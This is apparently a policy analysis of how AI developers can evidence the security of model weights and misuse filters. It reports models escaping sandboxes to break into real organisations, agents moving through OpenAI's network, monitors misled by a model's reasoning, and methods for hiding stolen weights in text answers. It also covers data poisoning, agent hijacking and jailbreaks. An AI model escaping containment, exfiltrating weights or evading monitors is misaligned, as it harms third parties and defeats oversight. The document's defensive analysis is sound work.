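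A slow theft also gives the developer more chances to detect it. Brown and colleagues model a thief who hides weights in text answers to 200,000 fake accounts, with a 0.1% chance of detection each day. They calculate that stealing a model with 1.8 trillion two-byte weights would take about 6,000 days, with a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%. The fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, because a thief who moves more data is easier to spot.

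Detection helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving through its network, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. In those eight days, twenty channels each running at 100 kilobytes a second could have carried 1.4 terabytes, more than the size of the example model.

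OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Security reports need figures like this, though 30 minutes would still be too slow for the attack on 10,000 servers. To show that a rate limit works, a developer must state the size of the smallest useful stolen copy, the number of channels and their combined limit, and how long it takes to detect and stop a theft. It should measure that time in a drill by sending out a harmless file of the same size.

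### Checks for tampered training data

Appendix 4.4 covers sabotage as well as theft. Someone who can add documents to the training data may be able to teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. To prevent this, a developer can record a fingerprint of each data file when it accepts the file and check that the fingerprint still matches just before training. It can also search the data for suspicious patterns, such as an odd phrase that recurs in unrelated documents.

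Matching fingerprints show that nobody has changed the data since the developer accepted it. But much of the data comes from the public web, where someone may have poisoned it earlier. A search for poisoned data can also miss a pattern that nobody thought to look for. A report could give the share of the data that has a recorded source and fingerprint. The developer could also plant some poisoned samples of its own and report how many the search found.

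A saboteur who can edit the finished weights does not need to touch the training data. RAND's guide therefore also recommends verifying the weights with fingerprints and digital signatures. Appendix 4 has no such measure, which is strange because this check takes little effort and is more conclusive than searching the training data.

### Sandboxes and the test environments that were not isolated

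Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes as a way to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer. To run a program or open a file, an AI agent sends a command to the sandbox and gets the result back. The weights are on a different machine, which the sandbox should not be able to reach. An agent that tried to copy itself would find no weights in the sandbox and no route to the internet.

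Both barriers can fail. An engineer may leave a password for the weight storage in the sandbox, or a software flaw may let the agent break out of the virtual computer. Someone may also leave the internet connection open, as happened in the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The environments belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that they were connected to the internet.

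Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found that in six of them a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic found no attempt by a model to copy itself out.

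A model attacked someone in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how well the sandboxes worked, and a security report should instead give the number of environments in which the connection was open. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the runs covered. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

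In September, Anthropic disclosed that the review had also missed a set of records from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and the search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. An incomplete registry of weights creates a similar problem, since even a careful search will miss copies in places the registry leaves out.

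Logs of outgoing network connections would be better evidence than the models' own records, because they show connections regardless of how a model interprets or describes them. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, one type missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

OpenAI's incident was different because the company had tested and validated its sandbox. Its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a software installation service that the sandbox was allowed to contact. A successful test shows that a sandbox withstood the attacks tried at the time, but undiscovered flaws may remain. These flaws are a growing concern because the models inside sandboxes are now good at finding them. The report should therefore list every service that a sandbox can reach, including those the developer considers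 harmless.

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners that run cybersecurity tests to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to block all connections except the one to the model. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the main test, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

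"Our test environments have no internet access" describes a design, and Anthropic could have said it in good faith throughout the first half of 2026. Northmere could instead report that before each of its 60 evaluations in October, a tester tried to reach 50 outside addresses from inside the sandbox. It could say that every attempt failed for 59 of the evaluations, and that for the other, a connection was open and Northmere closed it before the evaluation began. It could add that the network logs for all 60 evaluations showed no outgoing traffic except to the model.

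## How to tell whether the protections work

Northmere's network logs can show that its sandboxes stayed closed in October, but they can't rule out other ways of reaching the weights. To rule those out, a developer needs an argument that connects its separate pieces of evidence to the Security Goal. The Code requires an outline of this argument. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends a similar argument for models that can help people make biological or chemical weapons. Their developers should give "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights.

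Any such argument has five premises:

1. The developer has described the attacker correctly.
2. It knows every route to the weights.
3. It has a control on each route.
4. The controls operate as designed.
5. Together, the controls stop that attacker.

The argument fails if any of these five claims is false. A developer that is 90% sure of each one, for unrelated reasons, can be only about 59% sure that all five are true. Evidence that controls operate is the easiest to collect, so a report can contain hundreds of test results and still provide weak support for the other four claims.

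### Evidence and objections for each premise

A developer can base its description of the attacker on attacks it has seen, government warnings and published cases, but these all describe the past, and AI is quickly making attackers more capable. OpenAI (2026) has broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that in July, before that release, three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They started with a malicious image and spent under $3,000 on AI. Their time and spending fall within RAND's OC2, the class of lone opportunistic professionals. They did not reach the weights, but a developer that judges attackers by their budgets would have underestimated them.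 The report should therefore date its description of the attacker and state which AI models it assumes the attacker can use.

To show that it knows the routes an attacker could take, a developer can search its storage for unrecorded copies, map the connections between its systems, and compare the result with a published list such as RAND's. People who did not build the systems should do this work. No search can prove that it missed nothing, and suppliers add routes that the developer may never see. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how outsiders got into a restricted Anthropic model with the help of information from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers. The outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights. The hackers who breached Mercor had entered through another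 compromised product, LiteLLM, and few developers would have included a supplier's supplier in their maps.

The natural evidence for coverage is a table that lists each route and the controls on it. An empty cell shows that a route has no listed control, but a control that is listed may protect only part of the route. Northmere's encryption, for example, protects against stolen disks in all but three storage locations, and it does not stop an engineer with an authorised account. Each cell therefore needs to include the share of systems covered and the attackers the control is meant for.

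Tests, logs and drills can show that a control works, but it may stop working the day after a test. Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet for months before anyone there noticed. A control can also fail because the model it contains has become more capable. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It attributed the incidents to a combination of the testing configurations, the controls and the models' advancing capabilities. Annual tests are too infrequent for controls that contain models, because several new models may arrive between tests.

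The best evidence that the controls work together is a staged attack that runs from the outside to the weights. Reviewing weaknesses one at a time is a poor substitute, because flaws that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds instructions to the AI agent through the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

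A rating on its own, such as the "at or just below SL3" that newspapers reported in December, is a conclusion about all five premises without evidence for any of them.

### The seven assurance measures in Appendix 4.5

In Appendix 4.5, Samwald and colleagues list seven measures for assuring that the mitigations meet the Security Goal. The Code does not connect these measures to an argument, but each supplies evidence for particular premises.

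| Measure | What it can test | A result worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent security reviews | Any of the five premises, depending on scope | Which systems the reviewers could not examine |
| Frequent red-teaming | Whether unknown routes exist, and whether the controls together stop an attacker | How far each team got, and what stopped it |
| Bug bounties on public-facing systems | Whether outer controls operate, and whether outsiders can find new routes | Serious flaws found, and the longest time to a fix |
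| Personnel integrity tests | Whether controls against insiders operate | How many people the developer tested, and how many failed |
| A secure channel for outsiders to report problems | Whether unknown routes exist | Time from a report to a fix |
| Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Whether monitoring operates | Share of the red team's actions that raised an alert |
| A security team that responds to alerts | Whether the controls together stop an attack in time | Time from the first alert to cutting off access |

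Only the independent review can test whether the developer has described the attacker correctly, because red teams normally accept the description and imitate the attacker it describes. The Code does not always require an independent review. Asking a national cybersecurity agency to comment on the description would be an easy remedy.

The Code calls for red-teaming that is "frequent" and "as appropriate", but gives no number. Developers can be even vaguer. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer, evidently OpenAI, writes that red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically", which a company that ran one exercise in three years could also truthfully write.

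In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for the path to its code repository. A criminal group or a state might well have paid more, so a bounty mostly attracts people who would not sell to them. A year with few reports can mean that the systems are secure or that skilled people were looking elsewhere. The report should give the top reward and the number of active participants so that readers can judge which is more likely. The Code's bounty covers only public-facing systems, so it provides little evidence of what an intruder could do once inside.

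Appendix 4.5 does not define personnel integrity tests. A tester posing as a recruiter might offer an engineer money for a file, or a fake colleague might ask an approver to skip a check. Suppose Northmere tries this on 20 randomly chosen people out of the 73 who can load decrypted weights, and all 20 refuse. If three of the 73 would have accepted, a random sample of 20 would still miss all three 38% of the time. The word "personnel" also leaves out AI agents, although Appendix 4.4 treats models as possible insiders. Northmere could leave a decoy password for weight storage where its agents will come across it, and report how many of them try to use it.

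The two main kinds of detection tool are endpoint detection, which runs on each computer and watches for suspicious programs and commands, and network intrusion detection, which watches the traffic between computers. A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the tools missed the attack. A red team can measure how much the tools miss by recording its own actions. If it took 200 actions that should have raised an alert and the tools flagged 120, the developer can report a detection rate of 60% for attackers who work that way. The developer should run the exercise without warning the staff who answer alerts, to find out whether they act on them. OpenAI's on-call staff did not in June.

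### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Companies often answer questions about their security with two documents that business customers already ask for. Neither is specific to AI.

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report must cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls that it believes meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether those controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months, and lists any exceptions.

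A Type 2 report is good evidence that controls operate as designed, and better than a company's own word. But auditors usually test samples. Suppose a developer processes 9,000 requests for access to weights in a year. Each request needs a second person's approval, but 5% don't have it. An auditor who checks 25 requests at random would find none of those 28% of the time. The company may also leave a cloud provider's controls out of the system it describes, which is a serious omission if the provider owns the machines that hold the weights.

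ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies a company after checking that it has defined a scope, assessed its risks, chosen controls, and set up regular reviews. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company can exclude some if it gives reasons. Certification is therefore evidence that the company has an orderly process for finding routes of attack and assigning controls to them. But the company itself decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies can differ greatly in how hard they are to steal from.

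A company can obtain both documents without naming the attackers it could stop, and without anyone having tried to steal its weights. A Model Report that cites them should specify the scope and dates, the exceptions the auditors found, and whether every system that holds weights is included, since a logo on a web page doesn't show these details.

### What ten failed attacks can prove

Suppose Northmere hires ten red teams, one after another, to copy a harmless file that it guards exactly like the weights, and all ten fail. Ten failures are too few to show that a real attacker would almost certainly fail too.

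If each of ten exercises has the same chance *p* of success and the results are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)^10. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If the true success rate were higher, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in 20, so 26% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The ten failures do not rule out a rate of 26%, but the true rate may be much lower. A reader who initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should now expect about 8%.

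| Exercises, all of which failed | Highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the ten teams succeeds, the limit rises to 39%, even if Northmere then fixes the flaw the team used. The repaired system is probably safer, but Northmere has to run new exercises to show by how much.

If each attack had a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four real attacks in a year succeeds would be about 70%. To bring the limit down to 5%, Northmere would need 59 test attacks in a row to fail. A leading developer could afford 59 exercises on the scale of RAND's OC3, even at $1 million each, but a single team would need almost 15 years to run them at three months each.

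Testing the stages of an attack separately is more practical. Ten teams could start outside and try to reach the network that holds the weights, while ten others start inside that network with an ordinary engineer's account and try to get the weights out. If all 20 fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 26% for each stage and about 7% for the two in sequence. Confidence in the combined figure falls to around 90%, because either limit could be wrong. The 7% applies only to attackers who have to pass both stages, so it doesn't cover insiders, who skip the first.

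These calculations assume that the exercises are independent. Ten attempts by one firm with the same tools and habits provide much less evidence than ten independent attempts. AI agents could make 299 attempts in a week, but copies of the same model will tend to overlook the same flaws, so the 1% in the table would be much too optimistic.

The limit also applies only to attackers like the testers. A hired team will not threaten an engineer's family or spend two years getting an agent promoted into the right job, and it usually agrees with the company beforehand which systems to leave alone. Ten failed attacks by OC3-strength teams set no limit on how often an OC4 operation would succeed. A developer that reports red-team results should state how many people took part, how long they had, what access they started with and what they were forbidden to do.

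### The Cathedral intrusion

Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, showed in October 2026 how much a test's result can depend on the attacker's approach. It had been looking for flaws in Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. If the test had ended before the agents were used, it would have counted as a success for Anthropic.

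The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and the company's internal Slack messages, including discussions of its most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

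Anthropic believes the damage was small and its defences partly worked. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company disconnected the affected services until the suppliers had confirmed their fixes, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, according to Inc. Russia's account of The Washington Post's report. A company representative said Cathedral had spent days on Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' tools, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity.

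Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It concluded that flaws in ordinary business software can expose even the most advanced organisations. Cathedral profits from alarm about such flaws because it sells AI-based security to the US government and to companies, and Infobae reports that investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play the intrusion down. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at The Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

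The intrusion is weak evidence either way about how well the weights were protected. If Cathedral kept its access to a minimum, it may never have tried to reach them, in which case the intrusion did not test their protections. To judge those protections, a reader would need to know how far Cathedral got and whether a control stopped it or it chose to go no further.

Some of what the agents could read would still help a thief. Internal messages may name the people who manage weight storage, or contain a password that someone pasted. Salary records show which of those people are paid less than their colleagues, which would help someone planning a bribe. The IT systems matter most because some of them, such as one that manages staff logins, could bring an intruder much closer to the weights, though others, such as a tool for ordering laptops, would be of little use.

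The case is also awkward for Anthropic's own policy, which lists "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" among the likely precautions against opportunistic theft of weights. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously but does not guarantee this. Cathedral entered through third-party applications three months after this version of the policy took effect. Anthropic may have controls on such software that protect the weights but do not cover sales tools, but its next report should explain the difference.

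Anthropic said that it had shut off Cathedral's access "the same day", but it is unclear which day it meant. If it meant the day of the first alert, the response was reasonably quick, but if it meant the day of Cathedral's report, the earlier alerts had not led anyone to stop the intrusion.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have recently let outside researchers work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design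 of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because METR may also work for rivals and the company fears leaks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when they matter enough.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

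Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test because it takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture, another evaluator, is harder to call independent because it and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to the same article. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, as most companies choose their auditors.

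OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the organisations' assignments.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
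| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests, over a six-week pilot, capture behaviour such as deception |

The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved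 approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an investigation is not independent if its subject controls so much of what the investigators see. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) This claim is too sweeping, because Apollo keeps some useful rights. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

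Apollo's rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that colleagues routinely bypass an approval step, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm the information, but not what the engineer said.

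Small teams also have an enormous amount of material to review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks, which Anthropic itself used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

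None of the announced assignments tests whether someone could steal the weights. OpenAI's first assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo's assignment comes closest, because a Security Goal must cover insiders, including a model that covertly works against its developer. METR has broad enough access at Anthropic to follow up an incident like Cathedral's, but it specialises in what AI models can and might do, not in defending networks and buildings.

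Embedded evaluators are also insiders, so a developer should count them in its Security Goal. Attackers can also target them. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Developers could extend the arrangement to security if they brought in people with different skills. An embedded security team would need to see the weight registry, the access logs and the full results of past red-team exercises, and to question, without a manager present, the engineers who run those systems. It would also need permission to try to take a decoy copy of the weights by any lawful route, including through suppliers that agree to take part.

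## Reporting on safeguards against misuse

Misuse safeguards are meant to prevent a paying customer from using the model to help build a weapon. They need a separate assessment, because a team's attempt to steal a decoy copy of the weights would not show whether a customer could do this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on these safeguards. The two products have the same weights. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners who defend important software, and it scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is open to the public, but when its classifiers (programs that check conversations for dangerous topics) detect a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. As a result, Fable 5 is only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8.

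A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, because the classifiers would still be on Anthropic's servers. A developer that says its filters reduce a risk should also state how likely it is that nobody else will run the model. If Northmere, the invented developer, is right that criminals have a 15% chance of stealing its weights within a year, even a perfect filter would leave a 15% chance that criminals get the model without the filter in that time.

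### What the Code requires

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under attack, given how the developer releases the model. Measure 7.3(2) requires the Model Report to describe all of these mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

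Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their case for accepting a risk depends on it. They have to consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Developers often test for circumvention by paying people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Such a test can easily miss a safeguard that somebody has switched off on one part of the service, as happened at Anthropic.

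Safeguards can become less effective even if the developer doesn't change them. Anthropic warned in May 2025 that its safeguards' effectiveness could shift as attackers and defenders adapted to each other. Developers also relax safeguards deliberately. According to The Next Web, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year. The recitals reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) stress continuous assessment for this reason, so a result should include a date and the version of the safeguard tested.

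Outside evaluators need more access than customers have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code's examples of adequate access include access to the model's reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. If a jailbreak produces an answer about a virus, for example, testers can compare it with an unprotected version's answer to see whether it is as useful or too garbled to help anyone.

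### What a useful result states

Anthropic concludes in the summary of its system card that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Readers can't judge such a conclusion without knowing who tried to break the safeguards, for how long and with what result. The table shows what Northmere could report about its filter for biological weapons.

| What to state | Northmere's entry for October 2026 |
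|---|---|
| Requests covered | Help with making or spreading biological weapons, in the 40 languages the service supports. A separate filter covers chemical weapons. |
| Traffic covered | 96.2% of all exchanges. The rest came from internal research (2.9%), contractors who rate answers (0.7%) and approved laboratories (0.2%). |
| Who is exempt | 140 researchers at Northmere, 2,300 contractors, and 410 named people at 31 laboratories |
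| Testers' effort and access | 24 people, half of them biologists, spent 1,900 hours over six weeks. They could see the filter's verdict on each request and use an unprotected model for comparison. |
| Successes | Three jailbreaks that worked on most test questions, and 11 that worked on a few |
| Time to repair | Two, five and 19 days for the three serious ones. The testers confirmed each repair. |
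| False refusals | 0.2% of ordinary requests, but 6% of questions from biology students and researchers |
| Likely change | A 40% chance that someone finds another serious jailbreak within three months |

Coverage can matter more than the quality of the filter. If a filter runs on a share *c* of traffic and stops a share *r* of the harmful requests it checks, a harmful request from a random part of the traffic gets through with probability 1 − *cr*. With 96.2% coverage and a filter that stops 99%, this probability is 4.8%. A filter that misses a tenth as many requests reduces it to 3.9%, whereas halving the uncovered traffic reduces it to 2.9%. The formula understates Northmere's risk, because an attacker who knows where the filter is off can send every request there.

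Developers also need to say whether a coverage figure refers to full checks or samples. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists sampling rates for Anthropic's monitors for misbehaviour by models inside the company. One monitor covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 requests. A developer that sampled customers' requests at that rate could truthfully write that it monitors all types of traffic.

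Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because hacking campaigns and weapons projects may not include any single request that looks harmful. A developer should therefore state whether its safeguards check requests one at a time or together, and how far back the checks can go.

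Exemptions are often legitimate, since a vaccine laboratory may need answers that a filter would block. But the developer has to protect exempt accounts as well as vet their owners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who spent about three weeks attacking other organisations using one company's stolen API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. If Northmere exempts 410 people, its report should also state how quickly the company would notice a stranger using one of their keys.

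OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, is a good example of reporting on testers. More than 400 outside testers spent over 9,000 hours testing the model for several kinds of harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals, although a separate monitor then flagged the answers. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing the weakness when it published the card. This disclosure is more informative than the number of hours because it shows that skilled testers could defeat the whole system. A later update should give the date of the fix and the result of a retest.

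Test results also depend on who does the testing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's disclosures that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. If so, a month with few or no reports from a public bounty programme is weak evidence that a filter is robust.

A filter that blocked every request would stop all misuse, so a developer must report false refusals as well as blocked misuse. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a set of filters had cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% while increasing refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with ten million ordinary requests a day, that increase would mean 38,000 more false refusals daily. An average can also hide a high rate of false refusals for one group, such as the biology students in Northmere's table.

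Over-refusal is harder to measure for Fable 5 because it often passes a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's apps tell the user when this happens. The summary of the system card reports "very low rates of over-refusal" in areas such as the company's usage policy and users' wellbeing. A biologist with an innocent question would also want to know how often the new classifiers send such questions to Opus 4.8, even though this isn't a refusal.

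### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic would have struggled to correctly fill in the line about contractors in Northmere's table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of its models helping someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It listed the protections on the more capable models, including real-time filters, red-teaming, fixes for jailbreaks, controls against theft of the weights, and manual vetting of users exempt from the filters.

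That description left out the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The filters had not run on any traffic from these platforms since May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these protections, so in practice everyone using the platforms was exempt. By April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had generated around 133 million exchanges there, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

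According to The Next Web, the cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters' blocking and their log. Anyone checking the log would have seen no alerts triggered by the contractors and might have concluded that they were behaving well. A developer can catch this kind of failure by testing every route to the model each day with a harmless phrase that the filters should block. If the model answers, the filters are not blocking on that route.

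After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had written during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

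This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it is weaker for the 378 conversations that looked like red-teaming, because staff read only 30 of them. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would have looked like red-teaming too. If five of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Staff could have read all 378 in a few days.

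Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that a group may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which a single conversation could solve. This is hard to settle in general because it depends on what each group already knows.

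In August, Anthropic corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". The February rating had relied on filters between dangerous people and the model, but the company wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Nobody had taken any weights, and the correction did not depend on a new jailbreak or a more capable model. A filter that performs perfectly in every test can still give no protection on a route that the developer left out of its assessment.

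The correction was right even if no contractor misused a model, because the rating is about what could happen. Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely. However, readers cannot tell how much the risk rose because, as thezvi points out, "very low" and "low" don't seem to have strict definitions. A table showing the filter's status on each route would have been more useful than either label.

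### The contractors' API key

Anthropic disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. The Next Web reports that an outsider's tip in April 2026 alerted the company to a few people working for its data-labelling vendors. A software flaw had let them get an API key that gave them access to models unrelated to their work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which was one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time and was running without the biological filters.

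Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them, so nearly all of the exposure came before anyone at Anthropic knew. A developer that reports only its response time leaves out how long the access lasted before it noticed, which is the more important figure.

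The Code deals with unauthorised access under Commitment 6 and missing filters under Commitment 5, so this incident concerns both. A developer could leave it out of both parts of a Model Report without writing anything false, by stating in the security part that nobody took the weights and in the safety part that the filters had withstood testing. The developer should describe such an incident in one part and refer to it in the other.

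### Distillation as a borderline case

thezvi was less worried that the contractors had used Mythos Preview to work on weapons than that they had used it for distillation. Anthropic's August report, as thezvi quotes it, defines a "distillation attack" as unauthorised, systematic extraction of a model's outputs to train a separate model, by someone who circumvents controls such as regional restrictions. A customer who openly pays for an account in a permitted country and trains a rival model on the answers would break Anthropic's terms, but would not fit this definition.

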